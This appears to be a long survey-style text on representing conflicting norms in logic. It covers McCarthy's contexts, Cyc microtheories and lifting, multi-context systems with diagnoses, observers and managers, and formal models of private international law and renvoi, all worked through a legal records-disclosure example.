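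Subscripts also lose information when one norm refers to another. Under the confidentiality rule discussed in the American Bar Association's opinion, a lawyer may reveal information to comply with a court order. Written with ist, this is a statement inside the profession's own context: ist(b, ist(u, O p) → ¬O ¬p). The subscript version, O_u p → ¬O_b ¬p, doesn't show that the exception comes from the profession rather than from the court or the agent's developers. Someone challenging the exception would need to know its source. Where nobody disputes definitions and no rule mentions another, subscripts are simpler and lose little.

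### One agent, one action

The agent can't determine from either notation whether to produce the record. We can show why by treating each context's local models as the ways of complying with its norms.

| Context | Ways to comply |
|---|---|
| Court order (u) | Produce the record unredacted, keep the log |
| Data protection rule (e) | Withhold it unredacted, withhold it redacted, or produce it redacted; keep the log |
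| Confidentiality duty (b) | Withhold it unredacted or withhold it redacted; keep the log |

Choosing one entry from each row gives six combinations. Because the agent acts only once, a combination is compatible only if all three entries describe the same action, and none of the six does. By Ghidini and Giunchiglia's definition, a model must contain at least one compatible combination, so there is no model in which the agent obeys everyone. The norms are still consistent as reports about what three bodies of rules require.

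An agent that never combines norms from different contexts avoids the problem but misses conclusions it needs. In the easier variant of the records case, the court would accept a redacted copy and no confidentiality duty applies. The obligation to redact then follows from the court order and the data protection rule together, and neither u nor e alone contains it.

What the agent needs is a working context. McCarthy and the logician Saša Buvač use one in their chapter of *Computing Natural Language* (1998), edited by Aliseda, van Glabbeek and Westerstahl, where a problem-solving context created for a single task draws on several organisations' databases. McCarthy's earlier notes contain a default rule for filling such a context. If w is a more specialised context than u, the rule for one norm reads:

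specializes(w, u) ∧ ¬ab(O p, w, u) ∧ ist(u, O p) → ist(w, O p)

Here "ab" is short for "abnormal". Whatever is true in u is also true in w, unless something marks it as an exception. If w inherits from all three contexts in the records case, it contains O p and O ¬r from the court, O (¬p ∨ r) from the data protection rule, O ¬p from the confidentiality duty, and O l from each. This brings back the problems that indexing avoided. With axiom D, these obligations are contradictory. Without D, the rules of combination and closure still make every action obligatory, including deleting the log.

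The exception clause lets the agent resolve the conflict but doesn't determine which norms to set aside. If the agent makes an exception to the confidentiality duty, the court order still conflicts with the data protection rule. Producing the record therefore requires a second exception, either to that rule or to the court's ban on redaction, whereas withholding it requires only one, to the court's demand for production. A program that minimized exceptions would disobey the court, regardless of the court's authority.

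### Cyc's microtheories

Cyc is the largest test of contexts in a working system. Douglas Lenat started the project in 1984 to write down common-sense knowledge as logical statements. The statements began as a single undivided collection, which Cyc's developers split in 1989 into contexts they call microtheories. McCarthy adopted his notation for contexts from the version R. V. Guha had already built into Cyc.

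Cyc's *Technology Overview*, a brochure from the company that sells the system, describes a system with about 1.5 million concepts and more than 25 million rules and assertions. Each assertion belongs to a microtheory, which lets authors state shared assumptions once. "Fluorine is a gas", for example, belongs to a microtheory that assumes the temperatures and pressures normal at the earth's surface. Statements have to be consistent only with others in the same microtheory, so two experts who disagree can each have their own, and a user can learn what each would advise and why.

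A relation called genlMt links a microtheory to more general ones, and a program working in the specific microtheory can use everything in the general ones, including what they inherit. The links can also run in a circle. According to a software project's documentation on cljdoc, OpenCyc has 49 groups of microtheories whose members all inherit from one another. Each member still stores its own statements, but a program working in one draws on the whole group, so the whole group has to be consistent.

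The brochure compares local consistency to treating the round earth as flat, which works because any small area is nearly flat. Neighbouring microtheories mostly agree, and when a chain of inference reaches distant ones and hits a contradiction, the program stops searching in that direction. This is sensible for general knowledge but helps less in the records case, where all three bodies of rules are directly relevant and the contradiction appears at the first step.

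### Arguments for and against

Besides using contexts, Cyc handles inconsistency by comparing arguments. Most of its statements are true by default, meaning that they have exceptions. The program collects all the arguments it can for and against a conclusion, rather than stopping at the first proof it finds. It then discards any that contradict themselves and weighs the rest to decide which to prefer. Each argument keeps its chain of justification, including who entered a statement and when.

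If strong arguments for and against a statement are incommensurable (no common scale ranks them), Cyc accepts neither the statement nor its negation. The brochure calls this "the right course of action", and for questions of fact it usually is. For example, someone with equally good evidence for and against a ship having docked should suspend judgement.

In the records case, the same policy would work roughly as follows. The court order supplies an argument that the agent ought to produce the record. The confidentiality duty supplies an argument that it ought not to, which by axiom D counts against an obligation to produce it. If nothing ranks one argument above the other, the program accepts neither "production is obligatory" nor its denial. Both arguments remain available, so the agent can tell a lawyer exactly which norms conflict. But until someone answers, the agent is withholding the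 record, which the confidentiality duty requires and the court order forbids. The deadline still applies while the program suspends judgement, so whoever builds the agent has to decide separately what it does in the meantime.

There is little independent evidence of how well this works. The brochure mentions hundreds of deployments and says that Cyc typically already holds over 99 per cent of the knowledge a new application needs, but these are the vendor's figures. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus objected in *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc contains and what it can do. Putting a confused axiom in a microtheory also does not correct it, as the inconsistencies that Schulz and colleagues found in OpenCyc suggest.

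### ResearchCyc in first-order logic

In *First-Orderized ResearchCyc* (2005), Ramachandran, Reagan and Goolsbey tried to do without Cyc's own reasoning software. They translated around 90 per cent of ResearchCyc, the version for researchers, into first-order logic, the language of most theorem provers. They managed this even though first-order logic has no operator like ist that applies to whole sentences.

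They handled contexts by adding a condition, V_c, which means "context c is visible". An assertion p in context c becomes V_c → p, and a genlMt link from c to d becomes V_c → V_d. To pose a question in a context, the user declares that context visible, which makes everything it inherits visible too. This works for ordinary assertions, and it shows that much of what microtheories do is switch sets of statements on and off.

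The translation fails when a statement in one context is about what is true in another. "If c is visible, then p" is automatically true when c is not visible, whatever p is. Under the professional rule, a lawyer may disclose information if a court requires it, and the translation turns the condition ist(u, O p) into V_u → O p. When the agent is working in the professional context and the court order is not visible, this condition is true, so the permission to disclose follows even though no court has been shown to require disclosure.

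The translation also fails for denials. ¬ist(u, O p) should mean only that the order does not establish a duty to produce the record. Its translation is equivalent to V_u ∧ ¬O p, which asserts that the order is visible and that there is no such duty, so it no longer distinguishes silence about a duty from denial of it. And if the user makes the court order and the confidentiality duty visible together, a single classical theory contains both O p and O ¬p, as the working context w did.

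## Rules that carry norms from one context to another

An agent that has to act on norms from several contexts needs a way to combine them. A lifting rule specifies when, and in what form, a program may take a statement that is true in one context and use it in another. The default rule that filled the working context w was a very simple lifting rule. It copied each norm word for word, which works only if the words mean the same thing in both contexts.

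### Prices that cover different things

McCarthy and Buvac explain lifting with an invented example about buying jet engines. General Electric (GE) and the US Navy each keep a database of prices. GE's price covers the engine alone, while the Navy's also covers the spare parts and warranty it expects to buy. GE lists the FX-22 engine at $3.6 million, its fan blades at $5,000 and a two-year warranty at $6,000. If a program copied the $3.6 million figure into the Navy's database, the entry would be false, although it is correct in GE's.

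The program works instead in a third context, set up for this problem, with a lifting rule for each database. Under these rules, GE's listed price is what GE charges for the item, and the Navy's price also includes what GE charges for the spares and warranty that the Navy assumes. The program uses the rules to derive a Navy price of $3.611 million, but it also needs to know which spares the Navy assumes. Neither database contains that information, so McCarthy and Buvac expect somebody to look it up in a manual and enter it in the third context. The Air Force's prices also include the cost of holding stock, and if nobody knows exactly how the Air Force calculates that cost, lifting can give only rough limits.

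The example comes closer to a conflict between norms if the Air Force's database contains the price it has budgeted and GE's contains the price it is asking. Lifting removes the spare parts from the budgeted price, so that both prices are for the engine alone. If the prices still differ, the two sides have to negotiate. Lifting rules can likewise ensure that "produce the record" means the same act in a court's order and a privacy regulator's guidance, but the court and the regulator may still disagree about whether the agent should perform it.

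Sometimes a sentence must change to keep its meaning. Akman and Surav (1997), in *The Use of Situation Theory in Context Modeling*, repeat an example of Guha's in which Fred tells Chris, "I like that flower pot to your left." Chris doesn't hear, and moves so that the pot is on the right. To repeat the message, Fred must now say "right". A norm such as "notify the local regulator" has the same problem when an agent in another country applies it, so the version carried over should name the regulator.

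### Four ways to lift a norm

Suppose w already contains the court's demand, O p, and the agent wants to bring in the confidentiality duty, O ¬p, from b. Let A stand for the assumptions the duty depends on.

| Way of lifting | What w then contains | Does the conflict return? |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | O ¬p | Yes |
| With the source's assumptions as conditions | If A, then O ¬p | Only if A holds in w |
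| As a report | O_b ¬p | No |
| By default | O ¬p, unless something blocks it | Only if nothing blocks it |

Lifting a statement unchanged is safest when the receiving context is a special case of the source. McCarthy (1990), in *Notes on contexts (for CYC)*, wanted to state once that "above" is a transitive relation and then use the fact in every more specialised context. Similarly, a firm's general policy can apply to each of its offices. But the profession's rules and the court order are not related in this way, and if O ¬p is copied into w, w then contains both O ¬p and O p.

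*The Dimensions of Context-Space* (Lenat, 1998) illustrates the use of conditions with an imagined context for the beliefs of the Heaven's Gate cult, in which a UFO is hiding behind the comet Hale-Bopp. A newspaper editorial would say only that *if* the cult's beliefs are right, there is a UFO behind the comet. Conditions can also narrow a general statement. In a context about infantry combat, where "person" means a male soldier by default, it may be true that almost everyone over 30 has a wife. Outside that context, the rule has to become "almost every male infantry soldier over 30 has a wife".

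Norms depend on assumptions about the facts and about which rules govern. The confidentiality duty assumes that the client has not consented to disclosure. If w contains that fact, the duty applies in full and again conflicts with the court's order. The duty also assumes that the profession's rules govern the request. If the lifted norm is conditional on that assumption, it becomes "if the profession's rules govern this request, do not produce the record". An agent can hold this together with "if the court's order governs this request, produce the record", and the two conflict only if both the rules and the order govern it.

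Lifting a norm as a report never reintroduces the conflict, because O p and O_b ¬p are compatible. But a report, like any indexed norm, does not determine what the agent should do, and a rule for making decisions from reports could reintroduce the conflict. It still seems a good habit to lift every norm as a report first, because the norm then stays on record whatever the agent later decides.

Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira, in *Norm Defeasibility in an Institutional Normative Framework*, use default lifting for contracts between software agents. Under one of their general norms, an order in any supply agreement obliges the supplier to deliver and the buyer to pay, both within two units of time. One agreement gives a supplier called Jim five units to deliver any order of more than 99 items. If Jim receives an order for 50 items, only the general norm applies. An order for 100 activates both norms,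 and the agreement's own norm defeats the general one because the agreement is the more specific context.

This defeat removes everything the general norm would have required for that order, including the buyer's duty to pay, so the special norm for Jim repeats that duty. If the special norm covered only the delivery date, the buyer would have no duty to pay, even though nobody disputed that duty. The method also applies only when one context lies inside the other, and each context can have only one parent. The court order and the confidentiality duty are not nested, so neither would block the other.

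### What lifting cost in Cyc

By 1998 Cyc's developers had used contexts for about nine years and had created thousands of them, and Lenat judged the original design inadequate. That design treated a context as a set of assumptions and the statements that held under them. To lift a statement properly from one context to another, Cyc had to compare the assumptions of the two contexts and add the missing ones as conditions. This took so much computation that the developers permitted only trivial cases.

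The program made so little use of assumptions that the people entering knowledge had little reason to write them down, and they rarely did. Doing so would also have been laborious. Lenat lists about thirty assumptions behind the advice to carry an umbrella when it rains, including that the person has a free hand, is not running a marathon and lives after the invention of the umbrella. Even if a statement depended on only one of its context's assumptions, a clash over another could prevent the program from lifting the statement into another context.

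The program also missed conclusions whose premises were in different contexts. If one context contained "if P, then Q" and another contained P, a user who asked about Q in a third context would get no answer unless both premises could be lifted there. A legal agent can miss a duty this way. Suppose a court's rules require the agent to seal any record about a minor, and the firm's own files contain a date of birth showing that the client is a minor. An agent working in a context that lacks either the rule or the date of birth will not discover that it has to seal the record. A missed conclusion is harder to notice than explosion, which produces some absurd results.

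Anyone who entered a statement into Cyc also had to choose the right context for it. Choosing carefully was slow, and careless choices led to wrong answers that someone later had to trace. Some people ignored the mechanism, which left Cyc with a few enormous contexts.

Lenat proposed describing each context by its position on twelve dimensions. They are time, type of time (such as "just after eating"), place, type of place, culture, sophistication or security, topic, granularity, modality (whether someone believes, wants or intends the content), preference among arguments, justification, and any remaining local assumptions. Lenat arrived at them by listing more than a hundred and repeatedly merging the most closely related. Each context is a region in a twelve-dimensional space, so a program can compare regions instead of reasoning about long lists of assumptions. For example, whatever held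 throughout the United States in the twentieth century also held there in the 1920s, because the century includes that decade.

The dimensions would help with some legal questions. An agent could use time and place to check whether a data protection rule was in force yet and applied in the country concerned, and it could use justification to record which authority had issued a norm. The dimensions would not settle the records case, where all three norms apply to the same record at the same time. The dimension for preference among arguments lets each context have its own way of resolving disputes, and those ways could also conflict.

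It is unclear how much of the scheme Lenat's company, Cycorp, built. The 1998 paper describes most of it in the future tense and leaves the details of the conversion to internal company documents. But it says the predicates for the justification dimension, which record the source of a context's information, were already in use. Documentation on cljdoc names a Cyc function for contexts defined by a period of time, which suggests the time dimension was built too. According to neonvagabond.xyz, most public information about Cyc disappeared around 2015, when Cycorp turned to commercial applications. There seems to be no public evidence on whether the twelve dimensions made lifting any easier.

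### Multi-context systems

Gerhard Brewka and Thomas Eiter developed a more general framework in 2007, building on the multi-context systems of Giunchiglia and others. It leaves each context with its own logic, so a database, a set of legal rules and a medical classification can exchange information without anyone translating them into a common language. Mu, Wang and Wen (2018), in *Preferential Multi-Context Systems*, restate the definitions:

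- A *knowledge base* is the set of statements stored in a context. The context's logic determines which *belief sets*, or sets of conclusions, are acceptable for that knowledge base.
- A *bridge rule* adds a statement to one context depending on what other contexts' belief sets contain or lack. It has the form (k : s) ← (c₁ : p₁), ..., not (cₘ : pₘ), which means "add s to context k if p₁ is in the belief set of c₁ and pₘ is not in that of cₘ".
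- A *belief state* consists of one belief set for each context.
- An *equilibrium* is a belief state that reproduces itself. To test a belief state, one finds all the bridge rules whose conditions it meets and adds their conclusions to the knowledge bases. It is an equilibrium if each context's belief set is acceptable for the enlarged knowledge base.

A system can have several equilibria or none. Suppose two firms share a file, and each keeps its copy exactly when the other does. Both keeping the file is one equilibrium, and neither keeping it is another. If the first firm instead keeps its copy exactly when the second does not, there is no equilibrium, because the second firm still matches the first and no pair of choices satisfies both policies.

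Weinzierl (2011), in *Advancing Multi-Context Systems by Inconsistency Management*, gives the example of a hospital that connects a database of patient records, a medical ontology and an expert system that recommends drugs. The database contains an X-ray result and a blood marker for a patient called Sue. Bridge rules pass both to the ontology, which classifies her illness as atypical pneumonia, and the expert system then recommends a strong antibiotic because a weak one would not work. If Sue is allergic to strong antibiotics, the expert system has to both recommend the drug and exclude it. It then has no acceptable belief set, so the hospital's whole system has no equilibrium.

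### The records case with bridge rules

The records case needs four contexts: the three sources u, e and b, and an agent context a. Suppose the logic of a accepts a set of duties only if the agent can perform them all together. One bridge rule brings in the duties from each source:

- U: (a : O (p ∧ ¬r ∧ l)) ← (u : O p), (u : O ¬r), (u : O l)
- E: (a : O ((¬p ∨ r) ∧ l)) ← (e : O (¬p ∨ r)), (e : O l)
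- B: (a : O (¬p ∧ l)) ← (b : O ¬p), (b : O l)

All three rules apply because each source contains the norms in its rule's conditions. Together they require the agent both to produce the record unredacted and to withhold it, so the system has no equilibrium. The table shows what happens if the agent switches off some of the rules.

| Bridge rules left on | Can the agent perform all the duties in a? |
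|---|---|
| U, E and B | No |
| U and E | No: it would have to produce the record unredacted, and also redact or withhold it |
| U and B | No: it would have to both produce and withhold the record |
| E and B | Yes: withhold the record and keep the log |
| U | Yes: produce the record unredacted and keep the log |

The agent therefore has two minimal repairs, meaning ones that switch off no more rules than necessary. It can switch off U, or both E and B. Switching off only E or only B leaves a conflict with the court order.

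Until somebody repairs the system, it gives no answers at all. It does not make arbitrary acts obligatory, but it does not support the duty to keep the log either, even though all three sources agree on it. If the firm had connected its billing records as a fifth context, the conflict would leave them without an equilibrium too. Indexing kept the contradiction out of unrelated contexts, but every context must have an acceptable belief set at once, so the failure still spreads to them.

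A repair changes only which bridge rules are active. After the agent switches off U, it does not follow the order to produce the record, but context u still contains that order.

### Diagnoses and explanations

Eiter and colleagues defined two ways of analysing a system without an equilibrium. A *diagnosis* is a pair of sets of bridge rules. Switching off the rules in the first set and adding the conclusions of the rules in the second, regardless of their conditions, gives the system an equilibrium. An *inconsistency explanation* identifies bridge rules that together cause the inconsistency, whatever other rules are active, along with any rules whose conclusions would have to be added to resolve it. In the records case, adding conclusions doesn't help because each one is another duty. The minimal diagnoses are {U} and {E, B}, and the minimal explanations are {U, E} and {U, B}.

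A rule appears in at least one minimal diagnosis if and only if it appears in at least one minimal explanation. Eiter and colleagues proved this in general, and Mu and colleagues restate the theorem. A lawyer who wants to see every norm involved in a conflict can therefore use either list, and a bridge rule about billing would appear in neither.

The option of adding conclusions matters when a bridge rule depends on the absence of information. Suppose the hospital has a rule that clears a patient for strong antibiotics if the database shows no allergy to them. Sue's record shows an allergy, so the rule does not apply to her. Forcing its conclusion anyway would restore consistency but give her a dangerous drug. Switching off the rule that passes on the X-ray result would also restore consistency, but it would leave her pneumonia untreated. Weinzierl concludes that a person has to see the possible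 repairs, and criticises designs in which bridge rules do not apply when they would cause an inconsistency, because such a system might drop the information about Sue's illness.

The way someone divides norms into bridge rules also affects which repairs are available. Suppose each duty in the records case had a bridge rule to itself, so that the court's demands to produce the record, not to redact it and to keep the log came in separately. There would then be three minimal repairs:

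- Drop the court's demand for production, and withhold the record.
- Drop the confidentiality duty and the court's ban on redaction, and produce a redacted copy.
- Drop the confidentiality duty and the data protection rule, and produce the record unredacted.

The redacted copy is a minimal repair only in this finer version. With one rule per source, it would require switching off both U and B, when switching off U alone is enough. The finer version also protects undisputed duties better. If only the court required the log, switching off all of U would remove that duty too, but all three finer repairs would keep it. Separate bridge rules for separate duties therefore seem better, although they give the agent more repairs to compare.

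### Preferring some repairs to others

A designer can exclude unwanted repairs by adding what Weinzierl calls an observer context. Extra bridge rules send the observer information about which repair is in use. If the designer has ruled out that repair, the observer has no acceptable belief set, so the system has no equilibrium and the repair no longer counts as a repair. In the records case, an observer could exclude every repair that switches off U, which would leave only {E, B}. Several observers can each monitor a different part of the system, so an organisation need not reveal its bridge rules to everyone. Similar constructions can select the best repair under any order of preference, but in general they need exponentially many extra bridge rules.

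Mu and colleagues rank the contexts themselves. Information may flow from a context only to others of the same or lower rank. Their method finds the longest run of ranks, starting from the top, that has an equilibrium, and considers only repairs that leave the bridge rules in those ranks unchanged. In one of their examples, with six contexts in four ranks, there are nine minimal ways to restore consistency by switching off rules, and only one leaves the rules in the two highest ranks unchanged.

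This method does not choose between the repairs in the records case. The agent context receives information from all three sources, so it must be in the lowest rank, alone or with other contexts. Suppose the court order ranks first, followed by the data protection rule, the confidentiality duty and the agent context. The first three ranks are consistent because no bridge rules connect them. U, E and B all belong to the agent context, so neither {U} nor {E, B} affects a higher rank, and both repairs remain available. Mu and colleagues also define a degree of inconsistency, the proportion of ranks outside the consistent part, which is 1/4 here. That figure depends on the agent context's position in the ranking and does not measure how serious the conflict is. The court's priority would have an effect only if someone ranked the bridge rules or the duties.

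### Context managers

Ordinary bridge rules can only add statements to a context. In *managed* multi-context systems, each context has a manager, a procedure that may also delete or revise statements. According to *Multi-Context Systems* (Cabalar, Costantini and colleagues, 2021), the applicable bridge rules supply statements with instructions attached, such as "add" or "revise". The manager then uses these to produce a new knowledge base, and the context's logic determines which belief sets are acceptable for that knowledge base.

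Weinzierl reports that the system always has an equilibrium if every context has an acceptable belief set whatever information arrives, and information never flows in a circle. In the records case, information flows only from the sources to the agent, so one manager that ensures the agent context always has an acceptable belief set would be enough. Where information does flow in a circle, managers cannot guarantee an equilibrium. In the two-firm example, each firm can follow its own policy whatever the other does, but no state satisfies both policies.

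The manager needs a procedure for handling conflicting duties. It could keep the court's demands and delete whatever conflicts with them, or it could delete every duty involved in a conflict, keep the log, and add a duty to ask a lawyer. Both would produce an equilibrium, but only the second would show that the norms do not settle the question. Cabalar and colleagues assume that a manager always produces the same result from the same input. This makes its behaviour easy to audit, but it can also make a programmer's arbitrary choice look like a legal conclusion. A manager that deletes duties should at least record each deleted duty and its source.

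### How hard it is to find an equilibrium

Deciding whether a system has an equilibrium can be much harder than reasoning in any one context, because a change in one belief set can activate bridge rules elsewhere. The usual method is to guess a short summary of each context's belief set and check that the summaries fit together. Brewka and Eiter assume that such summaries exist and that checking one is a problem in the complexity class Δₖᵖ. Deciding whether an equilibrium exists is then in Σₖ₊₁ᵖ. These classes belong to a hierarchy in which a higher k allows harder problems, so the result limits how much difficulty the bridge rules add. For a ranked system, Mu and colleagues also consider whether the first l ranks have an equilibrium and the first l + 1 do not, which requires checking that an equilibrium exists in one case and that none exists in the other.

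Searching for repairs can take longer still. Ten bridge rules can be switched on or off in 1,024 ways, and forty in more than a trillion. An agent can easily check the three rules in the records case, but for a large firm's rulebook it would need methods that avoid trying every combination.

Access may be a more immediate obstacle than computing time. Cabalar and colleagues point out that the algorithms for finding equilibria work in practice only if the program can inspect the contents of every context. A law firm's agent can query a court's public register or a regulator's website, but it cannot examine everything either institution knows. Contexts also appear and disappear, as when a new order arrives or an old one lapses. Ordinary bridge rules name fixed contexts, so Cabalar and colleagues add patterns with placeholders that the agent fills in when it knows which source to consult. If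 several sources could answer a question, the agent may choose the one it prefers. That choice needs care when the question is about norms, because consulting only the more convenient authority would hide the conflict.

### What could justify one repair

Weinzierl assumes that an inconsistency comes from a faulty exchange of information. This assumption is useful when a bridge rule refers to the wrong patient or an outdated law, because switching the rule off corrects a mistake. But in the records case, each bridge rule accurately transmits a norm that applies to the agent. Calling {U} a "diagnosis" suggests that the rule for the court order is faulty, when an agent that switches it off is deciding to disobey a court.

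Choosing the repair that drops the fewest bridge rules would favour {U}, just as minimizing exceptions did in the working context. But if the firm had written the data protection rule and the confidentiality duty as a single privacy rule, each repair would drop one rule. Counting duties or sources instead would avoid this dependence on how the firm writes its rules, but two minor duties don't necessarily outweigh one serious duty.

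The agent could also keep only the duties that remain after every minimal repair, which is a form of reasoning from maximal consistent subsets. It would then keep the log and have no duty about the record either way. The court's deadline would still apply, as it does when Cyc suspends judgement.

Justifying one repair over the other requires information about the norms that is not in the bridge rules. The firm might drop E and B if the law governing the request gives the court order priority over both. It might drop U if the court had no authority over a record held in another country. Observers and managers can carry out either decision once somebody has made it. If the agent has no such information, it can give a lawyer the two repairs and the two explanations, {U, E} and {U, B}, which show that the court order is involved in every clash.

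## Deciding which legal system's rules apply

Courts often hear disputes that involve more than one country, such as an English supplier's claim against an Italian customer. Private international law, also known as conflict of laws, is the set of rules a court uses to decide whether to hear such a dispute and which country's law to apply. An agent choosing between repairs similarly needs a reason for following one set of norms that doesn't depend on how many rules it would have to drop.

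Markovich, in *On the Formal Structure of Rules in Conflict of Laws*, points out that states treat one another's legal systems as equals. Each state therefore ranks the connections that a type of case can have with a country, such as a person's citizenship or the location of a house, rather than the countries themselves. This approach goes back to the nineteenth-century jurist Carl von Savigny, who looked for the legal system most strongly related to the case.

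### The steps a court takes

1. *Jurisdiction.* The court decides whether its country's courts may hear the case, and then whether it is the right court within that country.
2. *Classification.* The court decides what kind of issue it faces, because different kinds have different choice-of-law rules. An injured taxi passenger, for example, might have a claim in contract or in tort (the law of wrongful harm).
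3. *Choice of law.* A rule for that kind of issue selects a country. Many countries apply the law of the place of the accident to a tort, and the law the parties chose to a contract.
4. *Renvoi.* The selected country has choice-of-law rules of its own, which may refer the case to a third country or back to the first. The court decides whether to follow that reference.
5. *Public policy.* The court may refuse to apply a foreign rule that offends the fundamental principles of its own legal system. A country that allows only monogamous marriage, for example, may refuse to recognise a foreign polygamous one.

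A court does not always apply its own country's law. *The Modular Logic of Private International Law* (Dung and Sartor, 2011) gives the example of an Italian woman and an English man who have a car accident in Spain. If the man is hurt, he can sue in Spain or in Italy, where the woman lives, but an Italian court would still apply Spanish law.

### Legal systems as modules

Dung and Sartor represent each legal system as a set of modules, or separate collections of rules. A module can *call* another, which means it sends a question and uses the answer. A country has modules for jurisdiction, for the competence of particular courts, for choice of law and for substantive law, which settles disputes directly. A top module calls these in order. A separate module contains the facts of the case and accompanies each call.

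In the main example, a British company called Jones supplies software to an Italian company called Rossi. The contract sets damages of €20,000 for a breach but does not specify which country's law applies. Rossi breaches the contract, and Jones sues in Bologna.

1. The top module asks the Italian jurisdiction module whether Italy has jurisdiction. It does, because Rossi is domiciled there.
2. The competence module confirms that the Bologna court covers Rossi's domicile.
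3. The choice-of-law module sends contract disputes to a module for the Rome Convention, a European agreement on the law governing contracts. Without a choice by the parties, the convention selects the country most closely connected with the contract. It presumes that this is the main place of business of the party providing the "characteristic performance", which here is the software. The answer is the United Kingdom.
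4. The top module asks the UK's substantive module what Rossi owes. The answer is €20,000.

Italian law would have let the judge reduce an excessive sum, but that rule plays no part in the reasoning. A call returns only the answer to one question, whereas a bridge rule would have added a foreign norm to the court's own context, where it could conflict with others. EU regulations have since replaced the conventions in the model. The current ones, according to *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025), are Brussels I Recast for jurisdiction and Rome I for applicable law.

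Whoever enters the facts in the case module also classifies the dispute, because "This is a contract dispute" is one of those facts. For the taxi passenger, this classification could determine which country's law applies. Markovich lists the effect of different countries' classifications as an open question for formal work.

### When lawyers disagree about the rule

The presumption in favour of Jones's country holds unless the contract is more closely connected with another country. Courts have disagreed about how much closer that connection must be. In a 1992 case, a Dutch court applied Dutch law to a Dutch company's sale of a paper press, although all the contract's other connections were with France. English courts set the presumption aside more readily.

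Dung and Sartor give each doctrine its own module and model conflicts as attacks between arguments. An argument is a proof that may rest on assumptions, and another argument attacks it by proving the contrary of one of them. A set of arguments is *admissible* if its members do not attack one another and the set attacks every outside argument that attacks it. A *preferred extension* is an admissible set that is not part of any larger admissible set. Because the two doctrines are contrary assumptions, each belongs to a different preferred extension.

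A sceptical reasoner accepts only conclusions that every preferred extension supports, while a credulous reasoner accepts any conclusion that at least one supports. Dung and Sartor prefer credulous calls. They argue that if a foreign system makes Rossi liable under one doctrine but not under another, a lawyer should learn that both outcomes are possible. Credulous calls meet the requirement that an agent be told when the norms do not determine an answer, if the program reports both outcomes.

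Credulous calls can also mix incompatible answers. In a small example of theirs, one module supports p if it assumes not q, and q if it assumes not p. A second module concludes h if the first supports p and also supports q, which it checks in separate calls. Both calls succeed, so the second module concludes h, although no single extension of the first contains both p and q. An agent that made several calls about one case could rely on one doctrine for one answer and its rival for the next. To avoid this, it would need to record which doctrine each answer depends on.

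*Computing Private International Law* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2021) labels every rule with its legal system and adds meta-rules, whose conclusions can themselves be rules. For example, a meta-rule might let an Italian court use a particular American rule if the parties chose American law. The imported rule can then conflict with Italian rules, so the model also needs priorities among rules. This is less tidy than a call, but it can represent a court that has to apply foreign and domestic rules together.

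### References that come back

Sándor Farkas, a Hungarian, moved to France and became a French citizen, but still owned a house in Hungary. After he died, his siblings asked a Hungarian notary to settle the inheritance. Markovich, who describes the case as a true story, explains that Hungarian law referred inheritances to the law of the country where the person was a citizen at death, which was France. French law referred the inheritance of land and buildings to the law of the country where they were located, which was Hungary, so a notary who followed every reference would have gone back and forth between the two laws forever.

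Hungary's rules at the time avoided this. When they selected French law, the notary would normally have applied only its substantive rules and ignored its choice-of-law rules. But if the foreign law referred the case back to Hungary, Hungarian substantive law applied. The notary therefore used Hungarian inheritance law. For deaths since August 2015, both countries follow an EU regulation that normally applies the law of the country where the person last habitually lived. They would therefore no longer refer such a case to each other.

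Dung and Sartor leave out renvoi, noting that the Rome Convention excludes it for contracts. Their model could not easily include it, because they rank modules and allow calls only to lower ranks. If Hungary's choice-of-law module called France's, France's could not call Hungary's. The EU's Rome II Regulation, which covers torts, also excludes renvoi. The commentary *Article 24* (2019) discusses whether the parties can agree to allow it.

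*Renvoi in Private International Law* (Baldoni, Giordano and Satoh, 2019) treats each country as a modal context, much like the contexts in ist formulas. Putting [Japan] before a statement means that the statement holds under Japanese law. A variable can replace the country's name, so one rule can cover every country. If countries' laws refer to one another in a loop, the model applies the law of the country where the loop starts.

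*Reasoning About Applicable Law in Private International Law in Logic Programming* (Satoh, Baldoni and Giordano, 2020) describes a program that determines which country's law applies. The program keeps a list of the countries already consulted and stops when one appears for the second time. In the paper's example, the question is whether Taro is John's heir under the law that Japan would apply. Japan refers the question to John's home country, which refers it to itself, so the program applies that country's law. Whether Taro is an heir depends on whether he is John's legitimate child, which depends on whether John was married. The program looks up the applicable law again for each of these issues.

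*Arguing About Choosing a Normative System*, by van Berkel, Markovich and colleagues, presents another model, which lets each country set its own limit on references. It builds on input/output logic, which treats a norm as a pair made up of a situation and what is obligatory in it. An argument can support applying a country's law or attack another argument for doing so. In the Farkas case, the reference to France supports applying French law, but the reference back to Hungary attacks that argument and supports applying Hungarian law.

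The table compares four ways of stopping the referrals. The process starts in a court in country A, and the arrows show where each country's rules refer the case.

| Stopping rule | Law applied if A → B → A | Law applied if A → B → C → D → B |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore B's choice-of-law rules | B | B |
| Ignore them unless B refers back to A | A | B |
| Continue until a country repeats, then apply its law | A | B |
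| Stop after two references | A | C |

All four rules produce an answer, but the answers can differ. A claimant who can choose where to sue may therefore be able to choose which law applies, a practice called forum shopping. Van Berkel and colleagues illustrate it with three countries that refer a case to one another in a circle. A case that starts in country 1 is decided under the law of country 3, while a case that starts in country 2 or 3 is decided under the law of country 2. In their model, one obligation holds wherever the claimant sues, and another depends on that choice. The law of country 3 also contains two norms that contradict each other, so the court can still face a conflict after it has settled which law applies.

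Some legal doctrines do not guarantee an answer. For a few issues, such as the validity of some wills, English judges have tried to decide as the foreign court would, including how it would treat renvoi. If the foreign court also tried to decide as the English court would, each court's answer would depend on the other's.

### How well programs apply the steps

Arg-tuProlog is a software tool that implements modular argumentation. In *Arg-tuProlog*, Calegari, Contissa and colleagues test it on a complaint against Marius, who lives in Rome. If his business is also in Rome, the tool assigns the case to the Rome court. If his business is in Sofia, the tool reports that the Rome and Sofia courts both have jurisdiction, under different national laws, and does not choose between them. Reporting both is correct because two courts can both have the power to hear a case, although Calegari and colleagues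 call this result an inconsistency. A user would also need to know that the claimant picks the court, and that EU rules generally make a second court wait if someone brings the same dispute there.

*Implementation of Choice of Jurisdiction and Law in Private International Law* (Giordano, 2021) describes another program that covers both jurisdiction and applicable law. The program extends PROLEG, a language for writing legal rules and their exceptions. In all these systems, people must translate the law into rules by hand.

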